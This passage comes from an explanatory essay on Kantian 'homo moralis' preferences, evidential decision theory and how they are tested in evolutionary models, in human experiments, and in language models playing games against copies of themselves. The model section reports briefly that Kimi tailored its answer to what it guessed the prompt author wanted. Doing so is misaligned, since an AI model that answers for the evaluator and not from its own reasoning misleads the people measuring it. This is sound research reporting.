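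Other utility functions also work. For any given choice by the partner, adding the same number to the utility of both of an agent's options does not change which option is better. One such shift turns the altruist's utility function into a weighted average of two payoffs: what the agent would get if its partner chose as it did, with weight r, and what it actually gets, with weight 1 − r. The biologist Alan Grafen proposed this average in 1979, and it is the formula for homo moralis. We therefore can't tell from the donation game whether a cooperator is an altruist, a moral agent or a selfish evidential reasoner.

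Altruism is no longer a candidate for the stable preference when two cooperators achieve more together than the sum of what each gives. Suppose r is 0.4 and two cooperators in the donation game each get an extra 0.8, for a payoff of 1.8 each. A rare cooperator among defectors then earns 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 on average, so cooperation spreads. An altruist who puts a weight of 0.4 on its partner's payoff values cooperating with a defector at −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so a population of such altruists can remain in mutual defection. Homo moralis with κ = 0.4 and the evidential reasoner with r = 0.4 both value cooperating at 0.12, so they cooperate. Okasha and Martens proved that Grafen's average matches selection throughout this family of games, while the altruist's sum does not.

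Paternotte (2020) describes the approach as local, and Okasha and Martens agree that what is maximised, if anything, has to be worked out case by case. They also have to assume that r stays constant as the population changes, because a goal that shifted with the population would explain nothing. An evidential reasoner doesn't need this assumption, because beliefs are supposed to change when the facts change.

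Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, disputes a step in the argument that selection favours the evidential view of rational choice. The paper contrasts two mathematically equivalent ways of modelling the evolution of altruism. Biologists can count the help an individual gives, weighted by relatedness (inclusive fitness), or the help it receives from partners who tend to be like it (direct fitness). In the donation game, cooperators do better by 2r − 1 by either method. Counting help received resembles evidential reasoning, since an agent's act does not cause its partner to help.

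According to *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly, and its structure is analogous to that of causal decision theory. In causal decision theory, an outcome's probability can depend on the act only where the dependence is causal rather than merely evidential (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). So a causal reasoner can also follow Hamilton's rule, provided it cares about its partner.

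Causal accounts have a problem when the effects of helping are not additive. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, compared the cost of helping in the general version of the rule, which is a statistical regression coefficient, with the cost that a hypothetical experiment would measure. The two differ. In the example with the extra 0.8, suppose that 10% of the population cooperates. Making a randomly chosen individual cooperate instead of defect, with its partner unchanged, costs it 0.92 on average, but the regression gives 0.74. The regression mixes the effect of an act with information about whom cooperators tend to meet. This dispute is about how to explain selection, and it does not show how the organisms themselves reason.

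### What an agent's own act is evidence of

An evidential reasoner is justified in using r = σ only if its act is that strong a sign of what its partner will do. In a uniform population, it is hard to say what would make this true. Okasha and Martens define r as the covariance between partners' types divided by the variance of types. If everybody has the same type, both are zero and the ratio is undefined. Alger and Weibull's σ avoids this problem because it is a limit, so it describes how a mutant would be matched even when the population contains no mutants.

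Consider siblings, with σ = 1/2, who all play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2 and cooperate two thirds of the time. One of them wonders what it would learn about its sibling if it found itself cooperating for certain. That depends on why it did so:

- If its hand slipped, its sibling will still cooperate two thirds of the time, so r = 0.
- If this is where the reasoning that everyone in the population shares really leads, its sibling will reach the same conclusion, so r = 1.
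- If it is a rare mutant, its sibling is also a mutant with probability 1/2, so r = 1/2.

Only the mutant explanation gives r = σ. For this to hold, an agent must treat any departure from normal behaviour as a sign that it is a mutant, and expect its partner to behave normally unless the partner is also a mutant. Even a small error rate makes r smaller than σ. If one sibling in a thousand is a mutant that always cooperates, and one resident in a thousand always cooperates by mistake, an agent that always cooperates is a mutant only about half the time. Then r is about 1/4, and an agent with that r defects in this game.

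Selection also does not favour the agents with the most accurate view of their partners. If everyone reasons in the same way and knows it, r is close to 1 and they behave like homo kantiensis, which mutants can invade in this game whenever σ is below 2/3.

In a mixed population, r can at least be measured, but it gives an evidential reasoner little guidance. Suppose some agents always cooperate, others always defect, and their shares have stopped changing because both types earn the same average payoff. An evidential reasoner who takes its probabilities from the population's matching records will calculate these two equal averages and have no reason to prefer either act.

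### The tickle defence

Most agents know something about themselves before they act, and this can remove the evidence that their act would otherwise provide. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If so, smoking would be a sign of cancer but not a cause of it, and evidential decision theory would seem to imply that people should give up smoking even though quitting would not prevent cancer. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a reply, known as the "tickle" defence. Smokers can feel their craving. If the gene influences smoking through the craving, smokers who already know they have the craving learn nothing more about the gene by smoking, so they may as well smoke.

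The same argument applies to siblings. Suppose that half of a population carry a gene that makes them cooperate nine times out of ten, that the other half cooperate one time in ten, and that σ is 1/2. A carrier's sibling is then also a carrier with probability 3/4. Someone who doesn't know whether they carry the gene, but learns that they cooperated, can conclude that their sibling will cooperate with probability 0.66. If they had defected, the probability would be 0.34. The difference, r, is 0.32, which is below σ because acts don't perfectly reveal genes.

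Suppose a carrier notices how strongly it is drawn to helping and realises that it has the gene. Its sibling will cooperate with probability 0.70 whatever the carrier does on this occasion, so r = 0. If helping lowers the carrier's payoff by 1 and raises its sibling's by 4, an evidential reasoner who doesn't know its own inclinations cooperates, because 0.32 × 4 is more than 1, but one who knows them defects. If helping raises the sibling's payoff by only 2.5, both defect. The gene spreads in either case, because σ × 4 and σ × 2.5 are both more than 1.

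The evidential reading of the 2013 theorem faces a serious problem because agents in Alger and Weibull's model know their own preferences but not their partners'. A selfish evidential reasoner who knows its own preferences learns nothing from its act that it could not already infer from them, so it behaves like homo oeconomicus. To resist mutants at a positive σ, it would generally need to care about something besides its own payoff.

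The tickle defence is weaker against exact copies. Each copy can know that they share the same preferences without knowing what those preferences will lead it to do. Until an agent finishes deliberating, it doesn't know the result, and its copy will reach the same one. Only an agent who could predict its own decision before making it would learn nothing from the decision. The defence therefore works best when a common inclination links two agents, as with genes or upbringing, and worst when they are linked by running the same reasoning. The index σ for siblings comes entirely from inheritance.

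### Preference, belief or decision rule

Someone who cooperates in a one-shot donation game may have a moral preference, a belief that the partner will act the same way, or an unusual rule for making decisions. For example, under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. All three lead to cooperation with a partner who is thought to be similar and who chooses at the same time, but they can lead to different choices in other situations. In the table, κ and r are both 0.7, and homo moralis judges each act separately.

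| Situation | Moral preference | Selfish belief in correlation | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy chooses at the same time | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| A copy has already chosen, and the agent is told what it did | cooperates either way | defects either way | repays cooperation, defects otherwise |
| The partner is a machine that cooperates at random | cooperates | defects | defects |
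| An advertisement has swayed both people the same way | cooperates | cooperates if unaware of its pull | defects |

When an agent learns what its partner has already done, its own act gives it no further evidence about the partner's, so the selfish believer defects. Homo moralis never expected to be copied, and it gains 2κ − 1 from cooperating whatever the partner does. A functional reasoner asks which plan would be best if its copy followed the same plan in the other role. That plan is to cooperate when moving first and to repay cooperation when moving second, because a copy that moves first can predict the response.

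The test is less decisive if homo moralis also evaluates whole plans, as Alger and Weibull assume when players have different roles. Homo moralis then cooperates after the other player cooperates if κ is above 1/2, and defects after a defection, just like the functional reasoner. Playing against a machine distinguishes the two better, but a moral agent may have a lower degree of morality towards machines than towards people, so defection against machines would not show that people's cooperation rests on a belief.

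One could also ask people what they expect their partners to do. A believer's forecast changes with its own choice, while homo moralis gives the same forecast whether it cooperates or defects. Finding that cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do isn't enough, because the forecast has to vary with the act for the same person. Carriers of the gene above correctly expect their siblings to cooperate 70% of the time and non-carriers correctly expect 30%, but r = 0 for each of them.

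Psychologists call a version of the belief reading social projection. According to *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012), people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation as they do. The paper introduces a modified prisoner's dilemma as a critical test and claims that the data from three studies support only this explanation.

Beliefs that are not about correlation can also produce cooperation. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated agents on a network in which each has three neighbours. The agents evolved false beliefs about the game that helped them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and kept their welfare higher. Each agent acted in what it believed was its own interest, so the agents evolved mistaken beliefs rather than a moral preference.

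### When selection favours false beliefs

*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) presents a model in which beliefs evolve and assortative matching may or may not favour agents who think that others are like them. Pairs of firms choose how much to produce without knowing how strong demand is. Each firm gets a private signal about demand, and the two signals are correlated. Most firms know how strong the correlation is, but a few newcomers are wrong about it and never revise their view. Actual profits determine which belief spreads.

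Suppose the newcomers think the signals are more alike than they are. A newcomer with a good signal then expects its rival to have one too and to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. But the newcomer is also learning from past prices how much extra output lowers the price. Its rival has usually produced less than the newcomer expected, so prices have been higher than it predicted. It concludes that output hardly affects the price, and it produces more. He and Libgober found that the learning effect is stronger.

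Which mistake beats the correct belief therefore depends on both matching and learning:

| | Newcomers learn how output affects the price | Newcomers already know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Random matching** | thinking signals are more alike than they are | thinking signals are less alike than they are |
| **Newcomers meet only each other** | thinking signals are less alike than they are | thinking signals are more alike than they are |

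Newcomers gain from producing aggressively when they meet ordinary firms, but from holding back when they meet only each other. Selection favours whichever mistaken belief leads to the profitable behaviour. So when firms meet only their own type and can learn, those that underestimate correlation do well.

The correlation here is between signals. None of these firms thinks that choosing a low output makes its rival likelier to choose one, so the model doesn't directly test evidential reasoning. But it does show that a high σ need not favour a belief in similarity, even when selection acts on that belief. He and Libgober also found that one way of seeing the world can be stable against another when assortment is low or high, but not when it is in between.

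In a uniform population, experience probably wouldn't correct the belief of an evidential reasoner with r = σ. Everyone plays the equilibrium strategy, so nobody finds out what partners do when someone plays something else. A false belief about that case can last, without lowering its holders' payoffs, as long as nobody experiments.

### Correlated with whom?

If an agent has good reason to treat its choices as evidence about others, that evidence mostly concerns agents who resemble it. People who make decisions alike often want similar things, because they got both their habits of thought and their values from the same families and schools. In the theorem, agents of the same type share preferences by definition, and a mutant's type only makes it likelier to meet someone with the same preference. Evidential reasoning would then support cooperation mainly among agents who share values.

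Suppose r is 0.8 towards partners who share an agent's values and 0.1 towards everyone else, and 30% of partners share its values. If the agent can't tell which partners these are, its overall r is 0.31 and it defects in the donation game. If it can tell, it cooperates with them and defects against the rest, much like the parochial agents who do well when partners can choose each other.

How much this adds depends on what it means to share values. If two people both want the same charity to receive as much money as possible, it doesn't matter to them who holds the money, so helping is worth it whenever it gives the partner more than it costs. They face no dilemma, and a causal reasoner cooperates as readily as an evidential one. If each wants money for itself, their values have the same form but conflict, and only then does evidence about the partner change what a selfish agent should do.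 The more closely correlation between partners follows shared goals of the charitable kind, the less cooperation is left for evidential reasoning to explain.

Agents that reason similarly can have different goals. Two lawyers with the same training may think alike and want opposite verdicts, and two copies of one AI model may negotiate for a buyer and a seller. Each has some reason to expect the other to reason as it does. Whether they count as the same type under selection depends on which trait spreads. The two lawyers are the same type if law firms copy the training of whoever earns most, but different types if firms copy the practice of defending one kind of client.

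## Experiments with people: how much Kantian motivation is found

In a one-shot donation game, altruism, a moral preference and a belief that one's partner will make the same choice can all produce cooperation. To estimate the degree of morality, κ, economists therefore use games in which these motives can lead to different choices, and they ask people what they expect others to do. Two laboratory studies did this with students, and in both a Kantian term helped explain some of the choices. The term's estimated weight was about 0.1 in the larger study.

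### One dilemma and six kinds of motive

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, analysed how 96 students in Zürich played this game. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5. The students played in 2003, ten years before Alger and Weibull published their theorem.

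Each student chose what to do as first mover, how to respond to cooperation, and how to respond to defection. They also estimated how often others would cooperate in the last two cases, and earned more if they were accurate. After that, the throw of a die decided who moved first.

As second movers, 45 of the 96 always defected, 36 repaid cooperation but not defection, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first mover. Miettinen and colleagues asked which utility functions could make these choices optimal, given what each student expected of others. Besides self-interest, altruism and homo moralis, they tried three others:

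- **Inequity aversion** is a dislike of unequal payoffs, at least as strong when one is behind as when one is ahead.
- **Conditional welfare** puts weight on the partner's payoff, and more of it when one is ahead.
- **Reciprocity** is the same, except that the weight can shrink or turn negative if the partner has defected.

Homo moralis needs a very high κ to return cooperation here. Because a die assigned the roles, it judges a whole plan covering both roles. Exploiting a cooperative first mover earns 20 more than returning cooperation, and a player moves second half the time, so exploitation adds 10 on average. If both players cooperated when moving first and returned cooperation when moving second, each would get 30. If both cooperated when moving first but exploited cooperation when moving second, each would average 27.5, halfway between 50 and 5. The moral term is therefore only 2.5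 higher for returning cooperation. Homo moralis does so only if 2.5κ is at least 10(1 − κ), so κ must be at least 0.8.

The table shows how well the six theories did when each of the four groups of second movers could have its own weights. The score in the third column is the share of students whose choices fit the theory, minus the share that would have fitted if choices and beliefs had been spread evenly over all the possibilities. Subtracting the second share penalises theories that are too permissive. The last column comes from a separate statistical estimate that allows for errors and penalises extra parameters. Lower values in that column are better.

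| Motive | Students whose choices fit | Score after the penalty | Statistical fit (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Homo moralis | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

Homo moralis comes first on one measure and fourth on another, and its success depends on letting κ vary widely between groups. When Miettinen and colleagues fitted a single κ to all 96 students, the best estimate was zero, and inequity aversion did best. They think one simple game cannot separate the motives well.

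Homo moralis also has an advantage in fitting the data. A player with a κ of 0.8 or more cooperates when moving first and repays cooperation, whatever they expect of others. The model therefore fits all 33 students who behaved this way regardless of the beliefs they stated, so this is little evidence in its favour.

### How selfish people can look moral

Someone who expects others to behave as she does can look Kantian while caring only about her own payoff. Among the Zürich students, those who always defected as second movers expected 35% of others to reciprocate cooperation, while those who reciprocated it themselves expected 67%. The actual share was 47%.

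Among players who repaid cooperation, 92% also cooperated as first movers, compared with 29% of those who always defected. Self-interest and different expectations could produce much of this gap. A selfish first mover with the average beliefs of those who repaid cooperation would expect about 22 points from cooperating and 15 from defecting. With the average beliefs of those who always defected, she would expect about 14 from cooperating and 18 from defecting. Without the players' stated beliefs, an economist might have attributed the whole gap to a difference in morals.

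Miettinen and colleagues estimated how much three factors influenced the students' expectations. The true rate of cooperation had a weight of 0.53, the student's own behaviour as second mover 0.27, and optimism, the tendency to expect whatever would benefit oneself, 0.19.

A second mover whose partner has cooperated faces no such uncertainty, because cooperating in return lowers their own payoff by 20 points whatever they expect of the partner. The 45 of 96 students who did so therefore had some motive beyond their own payoff or were not thinking about each move separately. We can't tell from this which motive they had, since a dislike of being ahead can also lead people to cooperate in return.

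### Eighteen games and a κ of about 0.1

Van Leeuwen and Alger collected much more data on each person in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023; journal version 2024). They had 136 people at Tilburg University play six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, all with different payoffs. Each person chose for both roles in every game and said what they expected others to do at every point. To discourage hedging, van Leeuwen and Alger paid each person for their choices in one randomly drawn game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another.

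Trust games show how the design separates moral motives from concern about how payoffs are divided. The first mover can stop the game, which gives both players 30, or trust the second mover. The second mover can then share, which gives both players R, or keep, which leaves the first mover with 10 and the second with 90.

Suppose a man is sure that his partner would keep, though he would share if he were the second mover. If he cares only about the payoffs he expects the two of them to get, raising R from 50 to 70 doesn't change his first move, because he doesn't expect them to get R. Homo moralis also considers what would happen if both players followed his own plan, in which case both would get R. If he doesn't mind earning less than his partner, he trusts when κ is at least 1/3 for R = 50, and at least 1/5 for R = 70. A man with κ = 1/4 would therefore start trusting when R rises from 50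 to 70, even though he still expects to lose by trusting.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated three weights for each person: dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, and Kantian motivation (κ). They left 24 people out of the main results because each had at least one implausibly large estimate, often a sign of erratic choices. Among the other 112, κ had a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, and ranged from −0.16 to 0.72.

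They also sorted people into types by their choices:

| | Share of people | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone treated as one type** | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| **Two types: the first** | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Two types: the second** | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With three types, κ lies between 0.09 and 0.15, and no purely selfish type appears. People differ much more in how they feel about being ahead than in κ.

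A κ of 0.1 changes behavior little on its own. A homo moralis who expects others to play as the participants did on average repays cooperation in two of the six prisoner's dilemmas with κ = 0.1, and in four with κ = 0.2. In the donation game, it defects at either value.

The estimate of κ also depends on how people value money. The figures above assume that an extra euro is always worth the same to them. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed instead that each extra euro matters less the more one has, the estimate for all participants together doubled to 0.20 and the model fit the data better. The estimates no longer showed an average dislike of being ahead, and 41% of participants seemed to enjoy it. κ is positive under both assumptions, but the experiment doesn't settle its size or whether these people are generous or spiteful towards someone who has less.

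### Does the Kantian term help to predict choices?

Adding a parameter to a utility function nearly always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, so Van Leeuwen and Alger used a measure that penalises extra parameters. By this measure, adding a Kantian term improved the fit about as much as adding reciprocity did. Adding both improved it about twice as much as adding either alone, which suggests that they capture different things.

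A tougher test is to predict choices that played no part in the estimation. They estimated each person's weights from 17 games and predicted that person's choices in the eighteenth:

| Motives included | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being behind or ahead | 55.2% |
| The same, plus κ | 55.5% |
| The same, plus reciprocity | 59.1% |
| The same, plus κ and reciprocity | 58.8% |

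Guessing at random would be right 20.8% of the time. Adding κ raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in models without reciprocity and lowers it by 0.3 in models with it. When van Leeuwen and Alger compared combinations of motives person by person, the best one included κ for only 21 of the 112 people, while it included a dislike of being ahead for 77. Pure self-interest was best for another 21. However, 18 games per person may be too few to detect a small κ, and versions with κ predict substantially better than the others in models where the marginal value of money declines and everyone belongs to one type or to one of two types.

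The experiment therefore gives better evidence that κ is above zero on average than that κ helps much in predicting what a particular person will do.

### What stated beliefs leave open

Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that their Kantian term is distinct from false beliefs about others, because such beliefs would affect the part of the utility function that concerns the partner's expected behaviour. This argument holds for someone who simply overestimates how generous other people are, because she reports her high expectation and the estimate takes it into account.

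It doesn't work for someone who thinks her partner's likely choice depends on her own. Suppose a selfish woman plays the donation game and thinks that her partner will copy her with probability 0.6 and otherwise toss a coin. She expects her partner to cooperate with probability 0.8 if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. Her expected payoff is 0.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so she cooperates and reports a belief of 0.8. An economist who holds that 0.8 fixed will calculate that cooperating lowered her expected payoff by 1, and conclude that she has a high κ or is an altruist.

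To detect a belief that other people's choices match one's own, an economist would also need to know what a cooperator would have expected if she had defected, but both experiments collected only one set of forecasts from each person. Participants also planned all their choices in both roles before learning which role they would have, so someone with this belief had a reason to plan to repay cooperation. Some of the estimated κ could therefore reflect this belief instead of a moral preference.

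Participants also stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted their forecasts to justify their choices. In one check, van Leeuwen and Alger replaced the stated beliefs with participants' actual behaviour. The types they found still had a positive κ, though the fit was worse.

### Judging by what would happen if everyone did it

People sometimes use a universal rule when they judge others. In 2020 the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues studied acts that are harmless when a few people do them but would be harmful if many did, such as using a powerful new hook to fish in a shared lake. Adults found such an act less acceptable when more people wanted to do it, even if few would actually do it. Children showed a similar pattern.

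These judgements are more direct evidence of Kantian reasoning than choices in a prisoner's dilemma, because predictions of what others will actually do cannot explain them. But people give up nothing by disapproving of a stranger's fishing hook. They might condemn acts that fail the test and still do them when money is at stake, so we can't infer the size of κ from these judgements.

### The same payoffs in different words

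Since homo moralis cares only about payoffs, changing the names of the options shouldn't change how it ranks them. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review evidence that names change what people choose. For example, people cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the options are "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or simply A and B.

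Names can change people's choices even when only one person makes a choice, so there is no partner's move to predict. In one such experiment, a participant chose between splitting money equally among three people and a less equal division with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when it was called "more generous", and more chose the equal split when it was called "more fair". A defender of homo moralis could argue that a name changes what people expect of their partners. That may be true in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain this result.

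How much people give also depends on the options they have. In another experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe, participants had $10 and could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When other participants could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. If someone prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing, adding an option they don't use shouldn't reverse that preference, and for homo moralis it wouldn't.

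Van Leeuwen and Alger used neutral labels throughout. Their estimate of 0.1 for κ therefore describes people who had little besides the payoffs to go on when judging what was right, and other wording might have produced a different number. If κ changes with the wording, it is less useful to treat it as a trait that stays fixed across situations.

Assigning roles at random may also have affected people's choices. The design requires random roles because the theory defines homo moralis for symmetric situations. But van Leeuwen and Alger mention earlier evidence that people are less selfish when they don't know which role they will have, and they suggest that Kantian morality might explain why. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) study that question in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*

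### The tests that Alger and Weibull proposed

In their 2013 paper, Alger and Weibull suggested a laboratory test of their theory. Strangers would play a game several times with changing partners, learn how the others had played overall, and then play once more. Researchers could check how well homo moralis, with a fixed κ for each person, explains the last round compared with established theories of social preferences. They cited a prisoner's dilemma experiment from 1990 in which personal moral standards explained behaviour better than altruism did.

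The two studies of students also compare Kantian motivation with rival theories, but the researchers asked each person what they expected others to do, rather than giving people information about others and assuming that they play an equilibrium. This is probably an improvement, because the Zürich students' expectations differed so much.

Alger and Weibull also proposed comparing cultures to see whether differences in assortativity, σ, explain differences in behaviour. This comes closer to testing the theorem, but neither study measured σ. Van Leeuwen and Alger leave such comparisons to future research and suggest looking at migration and conflict between groups, which matter in the later theory of structured populations.

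They note that their results agree with that theory, since nearly every type they found combines self-interest, a Kantian concern and some attitude to the other person's payoff. But the theory allows either altruism or spite, and the sign of the estimate changed with the assumption about money. The agreement would be stronger evidence for the theory if someone had used data on migration and conflict to work out whether to expect altruism or spite in the Netherlands.

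Alger and Weibull calculated a σ of 0.2 for a made-up example of business students, and van Leeuwen and Alger estimated a κ of 0.2 for real students at Tilburg when the value of money declines. This match is not evidence that κ equals σ, because nobody knows what σ was when the Tilburg students acquired their values.

Researchers could also test the prediction that a person's κ is higher with people closer to them, by having people play the same games with a sibling, a classmate and a stranger and checking whether κ rises with separately measured values of σ. Participants in both studies played only with anonymous partners, so neither study tested this prediction.

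## Experiments with language models: play against copies and trained-in preferences

The students in Zürich and Tilburg played strangers who resembled them to some unknown degree, but a language model can play its exact copy, because researchers can start the same model twice and give both instances the same text. They can also ask the model which decision theory it prefers and check whether its choices match its answer. In the studies below, models don't spread according to the points they earn. The results therefore describe dispositions that the developers' training has already produced, and don't show which of those dispositions would survive selection.

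### Knowing a decision theory and preferring one

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box because people who do so nearly always find the million. A functional reasoner also takes only the closed box, because the predictor has in effect run the same decision procedure.

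In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built DTBench, a benchmark of such questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 537 multiple-choice questions in it, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 test capability and have a correct answer, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box, and have no correct answer.

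Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. They think a perfect model would score about 100%, so this part of the benchmark can hardly separate the best models any more. They leave the attitude questions out of their index.

Models can also state their preference in answer to an open question. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 of 100 samples. A model that gave a different answer 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of producing 100 samples without an exception, so the stated preference is very stable.

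The attitude questions in DTBench are less informative about this preference. Each answer counts as agreeing with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. Functional and evidential reasoners both take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a copy, so a model that favours the functional theory will mostly score as evidential.

Answers to some attitude questions also depend on opinions about other things. One question cites a 2013 survey of users of LessWrong, an internet forum where functional decision theory is popular, in which taking one box was about nine times as popular as taking two. It asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with the evidential or the causal theory. Kimi K2.6, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chose the causal theory in 118 of 997 samples. Its reasoning contained a hostile remark about the forum in just over half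 of those 118, so answers to this question partly measure what the model thinks of LessWrong.

### One model's reasoning about its copy

A model that names functional decision theory should cooperate with a copy of itself. The research note on Kimi shows how it reached that choice. Kimi played one of two vendors at a fair, and its instructions said that the other vendor was the same model with the same weights, reading the same sheet. Each vendor could hold the standard price or cut it. Holding cost the vendor 1 and gave the other 2, as in the donation game.

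In a sample from the first step of the researchers' training, Kimi began with the causal argument and concluded that slashing the price dominates. It then reasoned that the other vendor would think the same way, reversed its conclusion several times, and ended by holding the price. Its final argument was that the two vendors would always act alike, so it was choosing between 1 for both and 0 for both.

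This sample isn't a clear case of evidential or functional reasoning, for two reasons. Kimi also guessed that whoever wrote the prompt wanted cooperation, since it recalled that many similar puzzles are designed to elicit it. And it assumed that two instances given the same text must produce the same output. Models usually choose their words at random, so two copies have the same probability of cooperating but may still choose differently. If that probability is p, each copy earns 2p − p = p on average, so both still do best when p = 1. But, as in the tickle defence, a copy that already knows p learns nothing about the other's choice from its own.

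Kimi's stated view was also firmer than its choices. Before training, the researchers asked it whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and it never answered "yes" in 20 samples. Yet they collected 32 versions of the dilemma in which its rate of cooperation varied. Since all 32 describe play against a copy, a model that consistently applied one theory would treat them alike. Training on payoffs later made Kimi more sympathetic to the causal theory.

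### Twenty rounds against a named opponent

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared how models play a 20-round public goods game when they think they face themselves and when they think they face another AI. In each round, every player received 10 points and put between 0 and 10 into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally.

With two players, each point contributed to the pool returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, a homo moralis contributes everything if its degree of morality κ is above 1/4. A selfish evidential reasoner that is certain its copy will match it also contributes everything, since both then get 16 instead of 10. A selfish causal reasoner contributes nothing. Over 20 rounds, even a selfish causal reasoner may contribute early on if it expects the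 other player to respond.

In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. The instructions also told models to prioritise collective welfare, to prioritise their own payoff, or neither. Every combination ran for 100 games.

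The second study repeated the first with reworded instructions. The models did not give reasons before choosing, and the experimenters named the opponent only once, at the start. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when the opponent had the model's own name. Both models in a pair received the same kind of instruction.

| | Collective, first study | Collective, second study | Neutral, first study | Neutral, second study | Selfish, first study | Selfish, second study |
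|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.25 | −0.47 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.98 | 0.15 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.44 | −0.26 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 3.25 | 0.53 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.17 | 1.96 | −0.47 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −2.83 | −0.08 | 0.11 | −0.40 | 2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models instructed to be selfish gave two to three points more to an opponent with their own name. Evidential reasoning predicts an increase, but it doesn't explain why models with the collective instruction gave such an opponent less. Each point in the pool adds 0.6 to the pair's total, so a model that cares about collective welfare should contribute everything whoever its partner is. Long and Teplica suspect that the models with the collective instruction were wary of defection by an opponent as capable as themselves.

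Most of the effect disappeared in the second study. The large differences in the first may have come partly from the experimenters restating the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated this as a hint, and in one game it complained of a seventh reminder that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4". Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds, but Long and Teplica thought the reminders could have made models suspicious in other rounds too.

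The instructions also never said that the opponent was a copy. They named the opponent's model, and the player had to recognise the name as its own. In one round, Claude Sonnet 4 took its own name as a sign that it was facing another AI, which might think differently from a human. If models often fail to make the connection, the study measures how they react to a name rather than how they reason about copies.

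In the third study the statement was true. Four instances of one model played together, all with the same instructions, for 50 games in each condition. Whether or not the experimenters gave the name, the players were equally similar, so only what the models had been told could make a difference:

- Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when it saw its own name. With the selfish instruction there was no significant difference.
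- Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more with the collective instruction, but with the selfish one it stopped contributing earlier.
- Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more with the selfish instruction. With the collective one it gave more only in the first five rounds.
- GPT-4o showed no significant difference with any instruction.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of the name under the collective instruction is therefore the reverse of its effect in the two-player studies. The games aren't quite comparable, though. If the multiplier stayed at 1.6, a point in a pool shared by four returns only 0.4 to its contributor, a net loss of 0.6. A homo moralis then contributes only if κ is above 1/2, instead of 1/4 in the two-player game. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in the third study were significant, as were 5 or 6 of the 9 combinations of instructions in the first two studies.

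These results don't show a stable policy towards copies, since the direction of the effect depends on the model, the instructions and the number of players. The four models are also older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment doesn't show whether models that unanimously name functional decision theory act on it.

### GPT-4o as a participant in the Tilburg games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play van Leeuwen and Alger's 18 games without telling it who the other player was. The table shows average cooperation rates in the six sequential prisoner's dilemmas.

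| | Cooperates as first mover | Repays cooperation | Cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
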